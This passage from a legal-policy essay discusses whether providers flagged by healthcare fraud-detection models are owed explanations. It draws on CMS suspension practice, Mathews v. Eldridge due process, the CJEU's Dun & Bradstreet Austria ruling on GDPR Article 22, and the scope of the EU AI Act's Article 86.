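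These critics all represent providers or sell services to them, so their accounts are poor evidence of how often CMS is wrong. CMS's totals don't show this either, because they include every suspended provider, whether or not the investigation later finds fraud. A count of suspensions that ended with no overpayment would be much more useful.

### Why CMS withholds detail

CMS has good reasons for not warning every provider before it stops payment. A sham hospice that was warned could submit a last batch of claims, empty its bank account and close. If the hospice knew which patients investigators planned to interview, it could also coach them or alter their records.

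If CMS published a limit of 90 percent, a fraudulent hospice could stay at 85 percent by keeping healthy patients enrolled for longer. The same concern affects what providers learn afterwards. In CMS's Medicaid training podcast *Credible Allegations of Fraud* (2015), a state official explains that the notice gives the general allegation without specifics about the investigation.

In its 2027 home health rule, CMS also refused commenters' request to define the risk factors that could lead it to revoke a provider's enrolment. It wanted as much discretion as possible, according to Howard Young, a lawyer quoted in Hospice News' *Home Health Rule Brings 'Unfettered' Hospice Oversight* (2026). The rule lets CMS revoke enrolment where it sees a heightened risk of fraud, which could include areas with unusually many hospices. A hospice accused of enrolling healthy patients can send their records,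 but those records would not help if the complaint is that there are too many other hospices nearby.

The main reply comes from due process, the constitutional requirement that the government follow fair procedures before or soon after it takes something from a person. US courts often apply a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government.

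For a suspended provider, the possible loss is large. The risk of a mistake depends on the model or measure, and a flag from claims data can be wrong more often than it is right. The value and cost of disclosure depend on what CMS would disclose:

| Detail | Value to an honest provider | Value to a fraudulent one |
|---|---|---|
| The claims in doubt | Lets it find the right records | Small, since it sent the claims itself |
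| The measure and its own result | Lets it correct an error or explain the cause | Some, but law firms have already published the measure |
| The comparison group | Lets it show that its patients differ | Some, since it could try to pass as another type of provider |
| The exact threshold | Shows how far over it was | Large, since it shows where to stop |
| Names of witnesses and planned interviews | Usually small at this stage | Large, since it could influence them |

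The argument for secrecy is strong for the last two rows and weak for the first two. It is even weaker for live discharge rates, because CMS already gives hospices reports on their billing patterns, and in slides, Ahearn tells providers to use these reports to check their live discharges. A notice could therefore include the hospice's rate, a list of the discharges that Qlarant counted and an explanation of how Qlarant chose the sample of claims, without revealing the exact threshold or any witness's name.

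The evasion argument is also stronger for some measures than for others. A clinic can easily change how many visits it bills per patient, but staying under a limit of 24 hours of care in a day would be much harder without billing for less care, which is what the payer wants.

When CMS has good reason to keep details secret, an independent reviewer could see the threshold and the full data, check whether CMS had applied the rule correctly, and tell the provider only the result. The Medicare rules provide no such review, but the European Union's highest court has required something similar in a dispute over a phone contract.

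### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, the company told her only that it had given certain data about her, such as social and demographic details, "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, even though she had been refused.

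The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what that phrase requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice answered that a person may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to find and easy to understand.

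The explanation is meant to let the person give her view and contest the decision, which she can't do without knowing the reasons. The judges added that a company must explain even a complicated system. An insurer with a model of 50,000 trees, like Achmea's, could not refuse an explanation because of the model's size.

A company cannot satisfy this duty by handing over an algorithm because, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough. CK could have received thousands of lines of accurate code without learning why she failed the assessment.

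The ruling suggests another form of explanation, the counterfactual. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Mill Lane's explanation might read: "The model would not have flagged your clinic if either your visits per patient or your share of top-priced codes had been ordinary." The clinic would learn from this that its flag depended on the combination of the two, which the SHAP shares don't show.

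Telling a clinic how many visits it can bill without being flagged would also show a fraudster how to avoid the flag. This was less of a problem in the credit case, since a lender usually does not object if a customer pays off debt to get a better score. A fraudulent clinic that learns the safe number of visits can bill for invented visits under other patients' names.

### Who can check the explanation

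The Vienna court had also wanted CK to be able to check that the explanation was true. It appointed an expert, who listed what she would need:

- the personal data used for each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value given to CK for each factor
- the ranges of data that received the same value
- a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers

With the items on the expert's list, she could have redone the calculation and checked whether the company had treated other people consistently. Most of the explanations discussed so far do not allow this kind of check.

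The EU judges pointed to CK's separate right to see her personal data and check that it is correct, but they did not adopt the list or expressly give her the means to test the explanation herself. They also held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the good result it had reported to her and the assessment that led to the refusal. An explanation of "equal weighting" would not be enough if the system had worked differently.

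The ruling therefore requires a faithful explanation, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's work on auditing suggests that an individual will usually need help to find out whether she has received one. Data protection authorities are better placed to check, because the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need from a company.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets protected its method. An Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would expose such a secret. The judges rejected such a blanket rule, because EU law requires the competing interests to be weighed in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the explanation contains other people's data.

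A similar procedure would suit a dispute over a fraud flag. Suppose a health insurer compared a doctor with 40 others and refused to name the others. A judge could examine the group, notice that none of the 40 assisted at operations, and tell the doctor the comparison was unfair without revealing their names. For a more complicated model, the judge would need technical help, as the Vienna court did.

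### When the GDPR covers a fraud flag

The ruling applies to decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which has several conditions. The regulation protects people, not companies, so a self-employed doctor or a patient could rely on it, but Alder Street could not if it were a company.

The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. A refusal to pay probably qualifies, but adding a doctor to a list for later review probably doesn't, unless being listed has consequences of its own.

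Most insurers would rely on the third condition, that the decision rests "solely" on automated processing, because human review would usually take a fraud decision outside Article 22. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU judges held that a score can itself be the decision if another party "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

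If a reviewer stops payment whenever a score exceeds 0.70, without reading anything else, her decision may therefore not count as meaningful human review. If she reads the records and dismisses half of the flags, Article 22 probably does not apply. The doctor then loses the right to an explanation of the score, even though the experiments on overreliance suggest that the score may still influence the reviewer's judgement.

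Where Article 22 does apply, a company also may not base an automated decision on health data unless the person explicitly consents or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. Either way, the company needs suitable safeguards. Health claims contain diagnoses, so an insurer that automatically refuses patients' claims would have to meet these conditions.

EU countries can pass laws that restrict the right to an explanation, including to protect criminal investigations or social security. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the law must define its scope and include safeguards against abuse. The law must also require that people be told about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose. A European health fund that wanted to keep its fraud thresholds secret might rely on such a law, but the general discretion that CMS has claimed would not be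 enough.

### When the AI Act covers a fraud flag

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and rely on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. They can demand a clear and meaningful account of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies even if the decision is not solely automated, so an insurer could not avoid it just by adding a human reviewer.

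The difficulty is that Article 86 covers only systems on a list in the Act's Annex III, and the list does not mention fraud detection in health claims. Three entries come close:

- Credit scoring is on the list, but the entry makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.
- Life and health insurance are on the list, but only for assessing the risk that a person presents and setting the price.
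- Public benefits are on the list, including healthcare services. This entry covers systems that public authorities use, or that others use for them, to decide whether people are eligible or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim benefits.

The exception for fraud detection is part of the credit entry, so it does not automatically exempt a system that falls under another entry. A non-binding introductory passage in the Act also says that systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk. A private insurer might cite that passage but would hardly need to, because its fraud model doesn't clearly fit any entry.

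The third entry matters most for a public health fund. If the fund used software to refuse a patient's reimbursement or reclaim the money, the patient could argue that the system helped to withdraw a public benefit. A provider has a weaker argument, because the fund pays it for services rather than giving it a benefit.

| Invented case | GDPR right to an explanation | AI Act right to an explanation |
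|---|---|---|
| A private insurer's software refuses a patient's claim for suspected fraud, and nobody reviews it | Probably | Probably not |
| A public fund's software does the same | Probably, unless national law restricts it | Arguably |
| An investigator reads a self-employed doctor's records after a flag, then stops his payments | Probably not | Probably not |
| She stops his payments because of the score alone | Probably | Probably not |
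| An insurer stops paying a company that runs a clinic | No | Probably not |

These answers are interpretations of the two laws, and no EU court appears to have ruled on a health insurer's fraud flag. National law or the provider's contract may require reasons even where neither right applies.

It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's duties for high-risk systems on the list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement may not cover it. A patient who invoked the right before December 2027 would probably face the argument that no system yet legally counts as high-risk.
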